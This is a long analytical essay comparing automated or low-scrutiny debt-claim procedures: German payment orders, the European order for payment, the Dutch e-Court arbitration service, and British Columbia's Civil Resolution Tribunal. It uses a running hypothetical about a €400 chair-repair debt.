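Much of the checking happens before the application reaches the court. According to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), the courts' website checks that the entries are plausible while the applicant fills in the form, and many companies send applications straight from their accounting software. Applicants can also print the application as a barcode and post it, and the court's scanners read up to 70 of these a minute. Staff still type in some paper forms, which takes about seven minutes each.

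The court rejects an application if it breaks a formal requirement, was filed with the wrong court or makes a claim that the law excludes, but it does not check whether the debtor owes the money. German law excludes claims from consumer loans with interest more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate, claims that depend on something the claimant has yet to do, and claims against debtors whose address is unknown.

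If the application passes, the court sends Jonas the payment order with an objection form, and he has two weeks to object. The town of Gerlingen, near Stuttgart, tells residents that objecting is free, requires no documents and can also be done orally at the court. A late objection still counts if the court has not yet issued the next order.

An objection stops Marta from enforcing the claim, but the case goes to a judge only if she or Jonas asks for that. Marta can ask in advance, when she applies. Before the judge, she must prove her claim as in any other lawsuit. If neither asks, Jonas keeps his money and no judge hears the dispute over the chairs.

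If Jonas does nothing, Marta has six months to apply for an enforcement order, and must declare anything he has paid in the meantime. The court again does not check whether he owes the money. In Stuttgart, the enforcement order comes an average of 42 days after the first application. It has the same effect as a default ruling, so Marta can have a bailiff collect the debt. *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren*, a guide from the Catholic charity Caritas, warns that creditors can also seize wages and bank accounts, and that the debt stays enforceable for 30 years.

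Jonas then has another two weeks to object, again without giving reasons. If he does, this time the court passes the case to a judge without anyone having to ask. Marta can go on collecting unless a judge suspends enforcement. If Jonas misses this deadline too, the order becomes final, although no human has considered whether he owed the money.

### How many cases there are

The Stuttgart local court introduced the automated procedure on 1 October 1982, and the other German states adopted it over the following years. In its first 40 years the Stuttgart court handled about 30 million cases this way and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders.

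The number of payment order cases in Germany fell from 8.6 million in 2005 to 4.8 million in 2019, according to a study for the federal justice ministry (Ekert, Meller-Hannich and colleagues, *Erforschung des Rückgangs der Eingangszahlen bei den Zivilgerichten*, 2023). State figures suggest that it is rising again. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, it grew from 1.3 million in 2021 to 1.8 million in 2025 (JM NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten*, 2026). In Hesse, it rose by 43% in two years, to 614,987 in 2025 (Hessisches Ministerium der Justiz, *Übersicht über den Geschäftsanfall in der ordentlichen Gerichtsbarkeit*, 2026).

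Payment orders far outnumber ordinary lawsuits. In 2024 the local courts of North Rhine-Westphalia received 1.7 million payment order cases and 223,173 ordinary civil cases, according to IT.NRW's *Organisation, Personal und Geschäftsanfall bei den Gerichten in Nordrhein-Westfalen 2024* (2025). Two courts, in Hagen and Euskirchen, handled all the payment orders.

Most applicants are businesses. Of about 337,000 applications in Baden-Württemberg in 2023, companies filed 195,000, and lawyers and debt collectors filed another 112,000. Private individuals filed about 15,000 themselves.

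The courts still need staff to process automated payment orders. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, Bavaria's audit office, complained that the state used more staff on payment orders than in 2004, although applications had fallen and a growing share were fully electronic. Orders against debtors abroad seem to have been especially slow, with each employee opening an average of 1.27 new cases a day in 2022.

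### The European order for payment

Marta could also use the European order for payment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006* (2006) created it for cross-border claims to a fixed sum that is already due. It has been available since December 2008 in every member state except Denmark. If the debtor is a consumer, the claimant must apply in the country where the debtor lives. This rule would apply to Marta's claim if Jonas's chairs are for his home.

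Marta describes her evidence on a standard form but does not have to attach it. Under Article 8, the court examines from the form alone whether the application meets the requirements and whether the claim "appears to be founded". The article allows this examination to "take the form of an automated procedure". According to the preamble, the person who carries out the examination need not be a judge.

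It is unclear how a simple program could judge whether a claim appears to be founded. It can check that the claimant gave a reason for the debt and that the sums add up, but it cannot tell whether the claimant's account is plausible. The regulation largely reflects this limit, since every order must inform the debtor that the court relied only on the claimant's information and did not verify it.

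Jonas has 30 days to object and does not have to give reasons. If he objects, the case continues under ordinary court procedure, or under the European Small Claims Procedure if Marta chose it and her claim qualifies. She can also state in advance that she would rather drop the case than continue it after an objection. If he does not object, the court checks the date of delivery and declares the order enforceable, and she can then collect in any participating country without further permission.

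A debtor therefore gets one longer period to object instead of Germany's two short ones. The period can begin before Jonas has seen the order, because the regulation allows delivery to his mailbox if his address is certain. After the period ends, he can ask for a review only in exceptional cases, for example if the order reached him too late through no fault of his own or if the court clearly should not have issued it.

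### Unfair terms that nobody reads

Under EU law an unfair term in a standard contract does not bind a consumer, and courts must look for such terms even if the consumer does not complain. That duty is hard to meet in a procedure where the court knows only what the creditor has told it.

The Court of Justice addressed the problem in *Banco Español de Crédito* (C-618/10), the June 2012 ruling that led Estonian lawyers to question their own procedure. A Spanish consumer had borrowed €30,000 to buy a car, under a contract that charged 29% interest on late payments. When he fell behind, the bank applied for a payment order. He had not objected, but a judge in Sabadell thought the rate unfair and cut it to 19%. The bank appealed, and the appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether a judge could raise the unfairness of the rate when the consumer had not objected.

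The Court of Justice ruled that national law may not prevent a judge who has the necessary information from checking for unfair terms before the consumer objects. It saw a significant risk that consumers would not object, because the deadline is short, a lawsuit may seem too expensive for the sum at stake, they may not know their rights, or the application may tell them too little. It also ruled that the judge must strike out an unfair term rather than soften it, because otherwise a lender could demand 29% interest knowing that a court would at worst reduce it to 19%.

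*Finanmadrid* (C-49/14), decided in February 2016, concerned payment orders to which nobody had objected. Under the Spanish rules at issue, court officials issued these orders but had no power to assess the terms of a contract. Once an order was final, the judge enforcing it could not assess them either. The Court of Justice ruled that if the official could not assess the terms, the enforcement judge must be able to do so.

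Together, the rulings mean that a court must be able to look at the contract at some stage, even if the consumer never replies, because the right to object is not enough by itself to protect consumers.

### How member states responded

Spain changed its law in 2015 to require court officials to pass applications based on consumer contracts to a judge, who looks for unfair terms before the order is issued. In 2023, after the Court of Justice had ruled on Italian cases, Italy's highest civil court similarly held that judges must check consumer contracts before issuing an order. A consumer whose contract no judge checked can still object when the creditor tries to enforce the order. Estonia made few changes to its procedure until its Supreme Court demanded more checks.

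The problem also affects the European order for payment. *Bondora* (2019) concerned an Estonian lender's claims against consumers in Spain. The Court of Justice ruled that a court may ask the creditor for the contract so that it can check for unfair terms. This check reduces the speed that automation was meant to provide.

Germany has changed much less. In January 2026 the official guide still stated that the court does not check whether the claimant is entitled to the money. Germany's main safeguard, which dates from around 1990, excludes expensive consumer loans from the procedure. In the 1980s some lenders had obtained automated orders for loans so expensive that a judge would have declared them void. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1987 that borrowers could stop enforcement if the lender could have known that a judge would reject the claim, and parliament then barred such loans.

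Software can apply this exclusion as easily as it can apply Estonia's limits on the cost of loans, but the exclusion does not cover other kinds of unfair terms, such as an excessive penalty for a missed instalment. Better software would not do much to detect these terms, because German applicants do not send the contract.

A defender of the German procedure could fairly distinguish it from *Banco Español de Crédito*, because the Sabadell judge had the contract in front of him, whereas a German court has only a form. The argument is weaker against *Finanmadrid*, because that ruling requires a check at the enforcement stage if there was none before, and a German bailiff enforcing an order does not assess the terms of the loan.

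### The case for relying on objections

The procedure is still easier on debtors than most appeals would be, because Jonas only has to return a form saying that he disputes the claim. It also spares people pointless lawsuits. If Jonas thinks the chairs are fine and has merely put off paying, a hearing would only add to his costs. Most debts are probably like this, and having a judge study each one would be wasteful.

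Objecting carries some risk, though. If Marta sues and wins, Jonas will normally have to pay the court costs and perhaps her lawyer's fees. If he thinks he owes only €300 of the €400, he might pay the whole sum to avoid this. German law lets him object to only part of a claim, which reduces the risk if he knows about it.

The defence works well for people who open their post and understand it. The Court of Justice was worried about people who don't, and a simpler form will not help those who never read it.

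### What objections reveal about wrong orders

The national statistics that Ekert and colleagues used record how many lawsuits followed a payment order, not how many debtors objected. In 2019 the local and regional courts completed 320,970 such lawsuits, equal to about 7% of that year's payment order cases, compared with almost 10% in 2005. The share of debtors who object is probably higher, because some creditors give up after an objection. These percentages are also rough, because many of the lawsuits began with payment orders from earlier years.

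About two thirds of the Stuttgart cases ended in an enforcement order, which suggests that at most around a third of debtors stopped the claim with a first objection. The true share is probably well below that, because some debtors paid and some creditors did not pursue the claim.

Neither number is an error rate. Debtors can object without giving reasons, so some who owe the money do so only to gain time. Others have a good defence but never use it, perhaps because they did not understand the letter. Objection rates would be more useful for comparing creditors. If one debt collector's claims drew objections three times as often as those of similar firms, the courts would have a reason to look at them more closely.

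To find out how many unopposed orders are wrong, researchers would have to check a random sample, as Worledge and colleagues did with default rulings in Los Angeles. They could compare each ruling with the documents in the court's file. The check would be harder in Germany because creditors there do not submit any documents, so researchers would have to obtain the contracts and invoices from the creditors.

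## The Dutch e-Court and consumer debts

The Netherlands abolished its court payment order in 1991. A private arbitration service called e-Court later partly replaced it, using software that ruled for the creditor when the debtor did not respond. e-Court handled 20,000 debt claims in 2017 and expected more than 40,000 in 2018, but it suspended its work early that year because Dutch courts had stopped giving permission to enforce its awards.

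### How e-Court came to handle only debts

Henriëtte Nakad, a former lawyer at the firm NautaDutilh, founded e-Court in 2009. Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, reported at the launch that a case cost €375 and that e-Court guaranteed a ruling within eight weeks. Experienced lawyers decided many kinds of dispute, including employment cases. The Raad voor de rechtspraak, the council for the Dutch judiciary, objected that words such as "court" and "judge" would confuse people. e-Court stopped using "judge" but kept its name.

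Enforcing the rulings was harder. At first e-Court had a notary record each ruling in a deed, so that a bailiff could collect the money without a court's involvement. The government rejected this method in 2011. e-Court then turned to arbitration, where enforcing a ruling requires a judge's permission, and brought some test cases. Two judges refused permission. Advocatie reported that they held that people who ignored e-Court's invitation had not agreed to arbitration, and that e-Court's rules gave them no chance to explain their position orally. Nakad said the judges' decisions were useful guidance, and e-Court added a right to a hearing.

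A customer's silence in response to a summons did not count as consent to arbitration, but standard terms solved this problem. *e-Court* (Netjes and Lodder, 2019), the most detailed defence of the scheme, describes a 2012 case in which a business added an arbitration clause to its terms after the customer had signed the contract. The customer knew of the change and did not oppose it, which the court accepted as consent when it granted leave.

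e-Court also wanted to put many awards into one application for leave and pay a single court fee. A court in Zutphen refused, and the justice minister agreed with it in a letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2012). The minister wrote that a judge must be able to check each award individually.

From 2014, e-Court accepted only debt claims. By January 2018, 94% of Dutch health insurers had named it in their standard terms. This is e-Court's own figure, which the minister for legal protection, Sander Dekker, cited in his answers to parliamentary questions, *Vragen van de leden Van Nispen en Jasper van Dijk* (Van Nispen, Van Dijk and Dekker, 2018). Health insurance is compulsory in the Netherlands, so few people could avoid the clause.

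e-Court's lower fees were one attraction for creditors. A company claiming between €500 and €12,500 in a state court paid a fee of €476 in 2018, while e-Court charged €85 plus VAT for claims of up to €5,000. For claims below €500, the state fee was €119, and bailiffs said the total costs hardly differed between the two, according to the Raad voor de rechtspraak's *Incassozaken* (2018), a report by a working group on debt cases. The number of default rulings in the lower state courts fell from 439,000 in 2011 to 250,000 in 2017. The working group gave several causes for the fall, including higher court fees and the rise of online arbitration.

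The same report casts some doubt on the figure of 20,000 claims. In a survey, bailiffs estimated that they had brought 62,101 claims under €500 to e-Court in 2017. Their estimate may include debts that people settled before the arbitration began.

### A €400 debt from summons to award

Suppose Jonas owes his health insurer €400 in premiums. The insurer's bailiffs, often the firm GGN, send him a summons headed "call for arbitration". Its fifth point says he has one month to choose a state court instead by writing to GGN. It also says that a state court would cost more, and that he can avoid e-Court's fee by paying within two weeks.

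Van Duin (2018), in *Art. 47 EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Civil Courts*, explains that since 2015 the Dutch civil code has treated arbitration clauses in consumers' standard terms as unfair unless the consumer has at least a month to choose a state court after the business invokes the clause in writing. Parliament wanted to prevent consumers from unknowingly losing the protection of the courts. Spain is stricter, and a clause that a consumer accepted before the dispute arose is in principle not binding there.

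If Jonas lets the month pass, the arbitration starts at 9:00 on a Monday. He has three days to challenge the choice of arbitrator, until Wednesday afternoon to ask for a hearing, and until 17:00 on Friday to upload a defence. If he responds to the claim, as only 12% of defendants did, both sides get a second week to answer each other, and a human arbitrator then decides.

If Jonas does not respond, the software rules. Nakad-Weststrate, Van den Herik and colleagues (2015), in *Digitally produced judgements in modern court proceedings*, a paper that e-Court's founder co-wrote, divide the process into seven steps:

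1. identify the parties;
2. establish that e-Court has the power to decide;
3. establish that the case followed e-Court's rules;
4. select the right template;
5. decide the result;
6. produce the award with a digital signature;
7. determine that the claim is not unjust or unlawful.

The software needed very little AI for this. The first three steps were ordinary administration, and the fifth usually meant awarding what the creditor had claimed. For the seventh, the program looked for anomalies such as very old debts or unusually high sums. It could not determine whether Jonas had already paid or whether the insurer had confused him with someone else. A human arbitrator reviewed the creditor's standard terms and arbitration clause before the software processed claims based on them, but that review did not cover Jonas's debt.

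Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, so e-Court issued the automated awards in the name of a human arbitrator, who did no more than random checks. Van Nispen and colleagues, in their questions to Dekker, referred to an arbitrator who had told journalists that he signed awards without reading them, checking the documents or speaking to the parties. Jonas's award would therefore be an automated ruling issued in a lawyer's name.

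Jonas could appeal within e-Court, but for a claim of up to €500 this cost €295 plus VAT, about €357, which was nearly as much as his debt. In the state courts he would have no ordinary appeal, because his debt is below the €1,750 threshold given in the Global Legal Post's *The Netherlands* (2026). But he could reopen the case by objecting to a state court's default ruling, which would help him more than an e-Court appeal he could not afford.

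### The court check that most awards may have escaped

A state judge saw an e-Court award only if the creditor applied for leave to enforce it. Each application cost €124, and most went to the court in Almelo. The judge briefly checked the award for serious defects, such as a missing arbitration agreement or a violation of the right to be heard.

Van Duin points out that the judge normally received only the award and did not hear from the consumer. The judge could therefore hardly tell whether Jonas had been given his full month or whether the claim included an unfair charge.

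EU law did not clearly require more. *Asturcom* (2009) concerned a Spanish phone company's claim against a customer. The Court of Justice held that a court asked to enforce a final award must check the arbitration clause for unfairness only if national law requires such a check on grounds of public policy and the court has the necessary information. It added that judges need not make up for a consumer's "total inertia". The Court of Justice was later stricter on payment orders, and Van Duin doubts that a consumer's silence is always inertia.

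Even this limited check was probably rare. The Raad voor de rechtspraak reported that many e-Court debtors, perhaps most, paid or agreed to instalments after a bailiff's visit. The €124 fee deterred creditors from applying for leave when debts were small. Applications rose to about 5,000 in 2014 but then fell back to about 2,000 a year, or one for every ten claims if e-Court handled 20,000 a year.

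Critics asked how e-Court could charge €85 for a service that included a €124 court application. e-Court told Netjes and Lodder that this was confidential, which they found "a bit odd", and they concluded that the creditors must be covering the difference. But if most awards never went to court, there was much less to cover, which may explain the low fee. In those cases debtors paid because of a ruling that no human had examined and that a bailiff could not yet enforce, and some of them probably did not know that.

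### The criticism of January 2018

In January 2018 the investigative journalists of Investico published their findings on e-Court with the television programme Nieuwsuur and the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, where the headline translates as "Verdict for sale". They reported that e-Court published neither its rulings nor the names of its arbitrators, and that defendants did not understand that they had a choice. One defendant, Dennis, never realised that he could go to a state court. His father said that e-Court's people presented themselves as real judges.

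A national organisation of social advisers, who help people with debts and benefits, published a critical report the same month. In it, André Moerman and Bart Houkes argued that the summons deceived defendants about their right to a court, and called for an immediate end to "commercial" justice. Moerman said that the people who came to social advisers often could not handle a case online. Houkes thought it was not enough for a computer to check undefended claims.

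Frits Bakker, who chaired the Raad voor de rechtspraak, called e-Court a "robot judge" and an opaque black box. Four months earlier he had said in public that a robot judge could work quickly, efficiently and cheaply, and that automation could handle most lawsuits in future.

e-Court suspected a coordinated campaign. According to a summary on the debt collection website Straetus, its chair, Erik Hanenburg, said that the judiciary saw e-Court as a competitor. He also said that state courts award undefended claims automatically too. e-Court promised to start publishing its rulings and a list of its arbitrators.

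In April the minister welcomed digital arbitration in principle but listed concerns in a letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018). In one reported case, the debtor had to pay for the summons after two weeks and the arbitration began after three, before the month had ended. e-Court replied that its software made an early start impossible. The minister also noted that insurers could bring claims against patients but patients could not bring them against insurers, and that nobody outside e-Court knew how far it checked for unfair terms. He found no legal basis for making debtors pay for the bailiff's summons, which in the reported case cost €133, more than e-Court's own fee.

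Some defendants who objected to arbitration got an award against them anyway, according to Van Duin, who cites an Amsterdam court case from January 2018.

### Whether the choice was real

Netjes and Lodder at first largely agreed with the social advisers' report. After analysing the procedure under the European Convention on Human Rights, they concluded instead that most of the criticism was political or protectionist. One of their main arguments is that the opt-out was real. An ordinary arbitration clause binds people before they know what the dispute will be about, but Jonas could still choose a state court after receiving the claim. He also had a month and five days to prepare a defence, compared with about a week's notice in a state court.

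The summons described the choice correctly, but hardly anyone opted for a state court. The Investico journalist Tim Staal said at a University of Amsterdam debate that only six people in total had done so (De Ruiter, 2018, *The robot judge of e-Court*). Some defendants surely preferred e-Court because it was cheaper. But if 12% of defendants disputed the claim and almost none asked for a judge, many had probably missed or misunderstood the fifth point of the letter.

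Netjes and Lodder cite a report that only five people in 33,000 cases had complained that they did not understand the process. This is weak evidence that the others understood it, because someone who does not understand a legal letter is unlikely to complain.

They also concede that silence is too weak a basis for giving up the right to go to court, and that e-Court should ask for explicit consent if it ever resumes its work. This undermines much of their defence. Most defendants never responded to the claim, so a consent rule would have left e-Court with few undefended cases to decide. They also accept that the letter should have made the choice more prominent and that debtors should not have had to pay for the summons. They leave open whether EU data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions, allowed the awards.

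The best evidence for e-Court concerns the month before arbitration began. Bailiffs told the Raad voor de rechtspraak that debtors settled many cases in that period, and creditors said that they reached people by email and WhatsApp who would otherwise have stayed silent. GGN reported three times as many payment arrangements as in court cases. Creditors said that about 33% of e-Court cases ended in default, compared with 71% in the lower state courts. The 33% figure is compatible with a 12% response rate if most of the other debtors paid or agreed to instalments before arbitration.

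These figures come from businesses that benefited from e-Court. The working group also pointed out that bailiffs can negotiate before an ordinary lawsuit, so nobody needs arbitration for that. Still, if Jonas does owe the money, a month to arrange payments of €40 at a time may be worth more to him than a judge.

### Whether state courts checked any better

Netjes and Lodder's other main argument is that state courts hardly examine undefended claims either. In their account, the court's computer calculates the sum and the judge merely signs. They add that courts check claims at random, whereas e-Court's software looked for anomalies in every claim.

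The Raad voor de rechtspraak gives a very different account of the courts' work, saying that judges check every undefended case for unfair terms and excessive collection costs, and ask the creditor for more information if necessary. It cites research by Xandra Kramer, a professor of civil procedure, which found that in 2011 judges wholly or partly refused 25% of undefended claims, so they were not merely signing what creditors sent.

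The courts were defending themselves against a competitor, and the research was seven years old by then. Many of the refusals may only have reduced the collection costs, but a reduction of €40 matters to someone who owes €400. There are no comparable figures for how often e-Court refused or reduced a claim.

e-Court's side of the comparison rests largely on its own word. Netjes and Lodder attribute to e-Court the view that it was probably less likely than a court to award an invalid claim. Their statement that nobody had ever proved its calculations wrong comes from the paper by Nakad-Weststrate and colleagues. Even if it is true, a program can add up a debt correctly when the debtor does not owe it. Nobody was likely to discover such an error while the debtor stayed silent and e-Court kept its awards confidential. On independence, too, they rely on an interview in which e-Court denied having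 contracts with the companies that used it or receiving referral fees.

They also suspect the judiciary of protecting its income, citing an estimate by the lawyer Matthijs Kaaks that the courts make a profit of €200 million a year from undefended debts. The Raad's own figures are much lower. In 2017 the lower courts collected about €91 million in fees from all civil claims of this type. The fees went to the justice ministry, which passed about €54 million on to the courts. But the ministry pays the courts according to the number of cases, so they did lose money when creditors moved to e-Court. This gave them a financial interest in opposing e-Court, but it does not make their objections wrong.

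### The Supreme Court questions

Dutch judges had disagreed for years about how closely to check e-Court's awards. After the publicity in January 2018, their national consultation body for civil cases decided that courts should stop granting leave to enforce them until the Supreme Court had ruled. The judiciary planned a test case with e-Court's cooperation. A creditor's award would go to the district court that includes Almelo, where the judge would put questions to the Supreme Court.

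Netjes and Lodder expected the questions to cover the automated default process, arbitration clauses in standard consumer terms, the reasons an award must include and how thoroughly a court must review it. They agreed with e-Court that Dutch judges were not impartial in the matter, and wanted the EU's Court of Justice to decide it instead.

When the article appeared in 2019, the Supreme Court had not answered the questions and e-Court was still not operating. It is unclear whether a judge ever sent them, or whether e-Court has decided any cases since. The refusal of leave was enough to stop e-Court, even though most of its awards had apparently never needed leave. A creditor has little reason to pay for an award that the debtor can safely ignore.

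### Plans to repair the state procedure

The working group behind the courts' 2018 report wanted to keep the state default procedure rather than copy e-Court. It found that the procedure was already fast, at an average of 19 days from the first court date. But it accepted several of the creditors' complaints. The summons was so complicated that even the creditors' lawyers called it unreadable, debtors could not respond online, and the fees were too high for claims above €500. The minister had already proposed cutting the fee for a company claiming between €500 and €1,500 from €476 to €300.

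The group also considered bringing back the payment order for claims of up to €5,000. Unlike in Germany, creditors would have to attach evidence, so that a judge could look for unfair terms. Dutch judges disagreed about the idea, mostly because they worried about debtors' legal protection.

Putting the courts online was harder than the reformers had hoped. In April 2018 the Netherlands abandoned a project to exchange court documents electronically after spending €220 million on it, against an original budget of €7 million. Despite its faults, e-Court had a working online procedure.

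### The resolution judge

The Dutch courts have since tried putting a human at the start of the case. According to the judiciary's website, Rechtspraak, some district courts now have a "resolution judge", who holds an informal hearing, tries to find a settlement and decides the case if that fails. The judge can also help people agree on a repayment plan with a health insurer, housing association or energy supplier.

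The court would invite Jonas to a hearing by letter, email or WhatsApp. The insurer would attend, as would a debt counsellor from his municipality, who could ask about his other debts and help him work out what he can afford each month. e-Court's creditors had also valued early contact and payment plans, but here a judge, rather than a bailiff working for the creditor, brings the parties together.

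The procedure normally requires both sides to agree to take part, so it does not reach the people who ignored e-Court's letters. In a trial that began in 2025 and runs until the end of 2027, the courts are testing a version that one party can start without the other's agreement, for disputes of up to €5,000 and some disputes about work. The main difficulty will be scale, because a judge and a debt counsellor cannot meet each of the hundreds of thousands of people whom Dutch creditors take to court every year.

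## British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

Unlike the Dutch resolution judge, who meets people at the start of a case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal starts them with software, and a human rules at the end if they have not settled. Writers on AI judges often cite this tribunal, although its software decides no cases. Until 2022, a party who disliked the first ruling could also get a fresh hearing in court, which many people would want if the first ruling came from an AI judge. The province then abolished that hearing for small claims.

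### What the tribunal is

The tribunal is part of British Columbia's public justice system but is not a court. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *About the CRT*, it opened in July 2016 to handle condominium (locally called "strata") disputes. It added small claims of up to $5,000 in June 2017 (all sums in this section are in Canadian dollars). Since then it has taken on vehicle accidents, disputes in societies and cooperatives, and claims about intimate images shared without consent.

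The provincial government appoints the tribunal's members for terms of up to five years. In March 2025 the tribunal had 18 members and 94 other employees, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025).

The tribunal's reputation for using judicial AI may come partly from the lists it appears on. IRCAI's *Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT)*, an entry in a register of AI tools, lists it under "Judiciary" and cites a Council of Europe resource centre on "cyberjustice and AI". But cyberjustice can mean any use of computers in the courts, and the service the entry describes, which helps people resolve disputes online without a lawyer, does not require AI.

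### From the first question to the ruling

Suppose Marta and Jonas both live in Vancouver and she has billed him $400 for the chairs. Marta starts with the Solution Explorer, a free, anonymous question tree on the tribunal's website. She answers simple questions and sees legal information based on her answers. She may also get a template for a letter to Jonas. If she still wants to make a claim, the Solution Explorer gives her the right application form. It is rule-based software, like the programs behind German payment orders. People wrote all of its content in advance, and the tribunal's vice chairs approve it.

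The Solution Explorer can influence whether Marta makes a claim and how she describes it, though it does not decide whether Jonas owes the money. If a confusing question led her to think she had no case, she might give up, and there would be no ruling to challenge. The tool does not record who its users are, so it is hard to know how often this happens. People whose applications seem to fall outside the tribunal's powers are better protected. Staff tell them about the problem, and they can withdraw for a refund or ask a tribunal member to decide.

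After Marta applies, Jonas receives a notice and must respond by a deadline. They can then negotiate on a confidential online platform. If that fails, a case manager tries to help them agree, and a tribunal member can turn their agreement into an order that the courts will enforce. The tribunal usually refunds the application and response fees if they settle at either stage.

If Marta and Jonas do not settle, they upload their evidence and arguments, and a tribunal member decides the case, usually from the documents alone, though the member can hold a hearing by video. The tribunal publishes its final decisions, except most of those about intimate images, whereas e-Court kept its awards confidential.

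If Jonas never responds, Marta can ask for a default decision. A tribunal member makes this decision too, but generally assumes that Jonas is liable, so human involvement protects him less than it would if he had replied.

### Where disputes end

By 31 March 2026 people had used the Solution Explorer 334,702 times and filed 59,740 applications. The tribunal had closed 50,332 disputes:

| How the dispute ended | Disputes | Share of closed disputes |
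|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or settled | 22,687 | 45% |
| Final decision by a member | 11,957 | 24% |
| Default decision | 11,357 | 23% |
| Other, such as claims outside the tribunal's powers | 4,331 | 9% |

There were more than five sessions for every application. The tribunal similarly reports that only 25% of sessions in 2024/25 led to a claim, and its annual report takes this as a sign that many people resolved their disputes on their own. Some surely did, but the tool is anonymous, so the tribunal cannot tell from its session counts how many people settled, how many gave up, and how many sessions were the same person going through the questions again.

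The "withdrawn or settled" category is broad. Many people withdraw because they have reached an agreement, but others may have decided that the claim was not worth the trouble. The share of disputes withdrawn or settled rose from 33% in 2018/19 to 54% in 2024/25, partly because vehicle injury claims, 91% of which ended this way, became much more common. Without them, the share in 2024/25 was about 48%.

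Members have made almost as many default decisions as final ones, so in roughly half of the cases they have decided, they had only one side's account or went ahead without a party who had stopped taking part. This is still a much better record than in the Los Angeles debt cases. Default decisions, together with a small number of decisions against parties who broke the rules, fell from 39% of closed small claims in 2018/19 to 22% in 2024/25. The tribunal says it has worked to get more people to respond, but its figures do not show which of its efforts helped.

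### Two years for a small claim

The tribunal's human stages have become much slower. The average time to resolve a dispute rose from 150 days in 2022/23 to 277 days in 2024/25. Claims about intimate images, which the tribunal prioritizes, took an average of 58 days.

These averages include disputes that settled early. In spring 2026 the tribunal's chair, Shelley Lopez, wrote in *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do* that a typical small claim that goes to a final decision can take about two years. About six months of that is spent waiting for a tribunal member after both sides have submitted everything.

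Lopez blames the number of new claims, which has risen by 66% since 2022 while funding has lagged. By the end of March 2026, the tribunal had received about 9,400 more applications than it had closed. The Solution Explorer can handle any number of visitors at little extra cost, but each unsettled claim it helps someone file needs a case manager and then a tribunal member. The tribunal therefore depends on its staff. When many of them went on strike in autumn 2025, the tribunal reported closing about 55% fewer disputes than usual that October.

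Human work is also expensive. In 2024/25 the tribunal spent an average of $2,109 on each dispute it closed, including overheads, and fees covered only about 4% of its costs. For Marta's $400 claim, the province might spend five times what the chairs cost to repair, although small claims generally cost less than the average. Moving the paperwork online made claims easier to bring, but deciding them is still expensive, and this is the strongest argument that supporters of automated rulings can draw from the tribunal.

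### What participants think

In the tribunal's 2024/25 survey, 80% of participants felt that it had treated them fairly. The share who would recommend it was 75%, down from 82% a year earlier, and 51% thought it had handled their dispute in a timely way, down from 67% two years earlier.

The sample is small and skewed toward people who brought claims. The tribunal sent about 11,000 invitations and received 487 replies, a response rate of 4%. Of the respondents, 71% had brought a claim and 20% had faced one. The survey also went to people still waiting for a tribunal member to decide their dispute, but not to people who had just received a final decision. We can therefore learn little from it about what losing parties think of the rulings, which is what someone designing an appeal would most want to know.

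The monthly results come from even fewer people. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for February had 46 responses. One person wrote that the process "needs to be much, much faster", and another found the word limits very tight.

### The fresh hearing that ended in 2022

Under the tribunal's original rules, a party unhappy with a small claims decision had 28 days to pay a fee and file a Notice of Objection, which made the decision unenforceable (Kerr, 2018, *The CRT's Legislation is Changing*). Anyone who still wanted to pursue the claim had to take it to the Provincial Court, where a judge could hear the whole dispute again.

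This procedure combined an objection like Germany's with a fresh hearing, so a determined debtor could treat the tribunal's ruling more like a recommendation than a binding order. Unlike in Germany, a human had often already weighed both sides' evidence before the objection.

From January 2019, the province no longer let people who had defaulted file an objection. They had to ask the tribunal to cancel the decision instead. In March 2022, the government proposed to abolish objections altogether. The Civil Resolution Tribunal (2022) told the public that judicial review would replace them, as in all the tribunal's other areas of work. The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia (2022) passed the bill that month, ending objections to decisions that took effect from 1 July 2022.

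In its notice, the tribunal justified the change only as a matter of consistency with the other areas. Cost was probably a consideration too, since the province was paying for a second full hearing over at most $5,000. Scott Stanley, a lawyer interviewed at the time for *B.C. proposes amendments to small claims, child support legislation* (Burns, 2022), thought the change "probably makes good sense" because a court should review the first hearing instead of repeating it. He would have preferred an appeal over judicial review, but he doubted that the difference mattered much. He also conceded that lawyers were in a weak position to complain because they had shown little willingness to represent people affordably in small claims.

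Strata owners had earlier lost the option to appeal to the British Columbia Supreme Court with its permission. Strata disputes filed since January 2019 can only go to judicial review. In 2018 the Canadian Bar Association's British Columbia branch (CBABC) objected to the loss of this appeal and to how little the courts could still correct.

### What a court can still correct

Jonas now has 60 days to ask the British Columbia Supreme Court for judicial review, according to Wikipedia's article *Civil Resolution Tribunal*. *I Want To Dispute A Civil Resolution Tribunal Decision* (2023), a guide from the local law firm Pushor Mitchell, warns that this is not a rehearing. Where the tribunal has exclusive jurisdiction or specialised expertise, the court mostly asks whether the decision was "patently unreasonable", roughly meaning obviously and seriously wrong. A Supreme Court case over a $400 debt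 would also probably cost Jonas more than he could win.

*Amimer v. Mills*, a 2024 case summarised in the tribunal's annual report, shows what this means for a dispute like Marta's. A contractor repaired a ceiling and claimed the unpaid balance, and the homeowner replied that the work was poor. Both sides submitted expert reports, but the homeowner had not let the contractor's expert into the house. The tribunal relied on the homeowner's expert and ordered the contractor to pay $3,000. The court dismissed the contractor's challenge because the tribunal did not have to order an inspection that the contractor had never requested, and its assessment of the expert evidence was not unreasonable. Before 2022, the contractor could have filed an objection and made the homeowner prove the claim before a judge.

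Courts sometimes overturn the tribunal's decisions. In one strata case, the main question was whether the president of the condominium's council had approved an owner's alterations, and the tribunal decided it without an oral hearing. The court sent the case back because the tribunal had not properly considered whether it needed a more thorough procedure to establish the facts. It held that when people have to represent themselves, the tribunal must consider this even if nobody asks for a hearing. In another case, the tribunal ruled that a building's bylaws allowed an inflatable hot tub on a roof-top balcony because it was "patio furniture". The Supreme Court let this stand, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and substituted its own decision.

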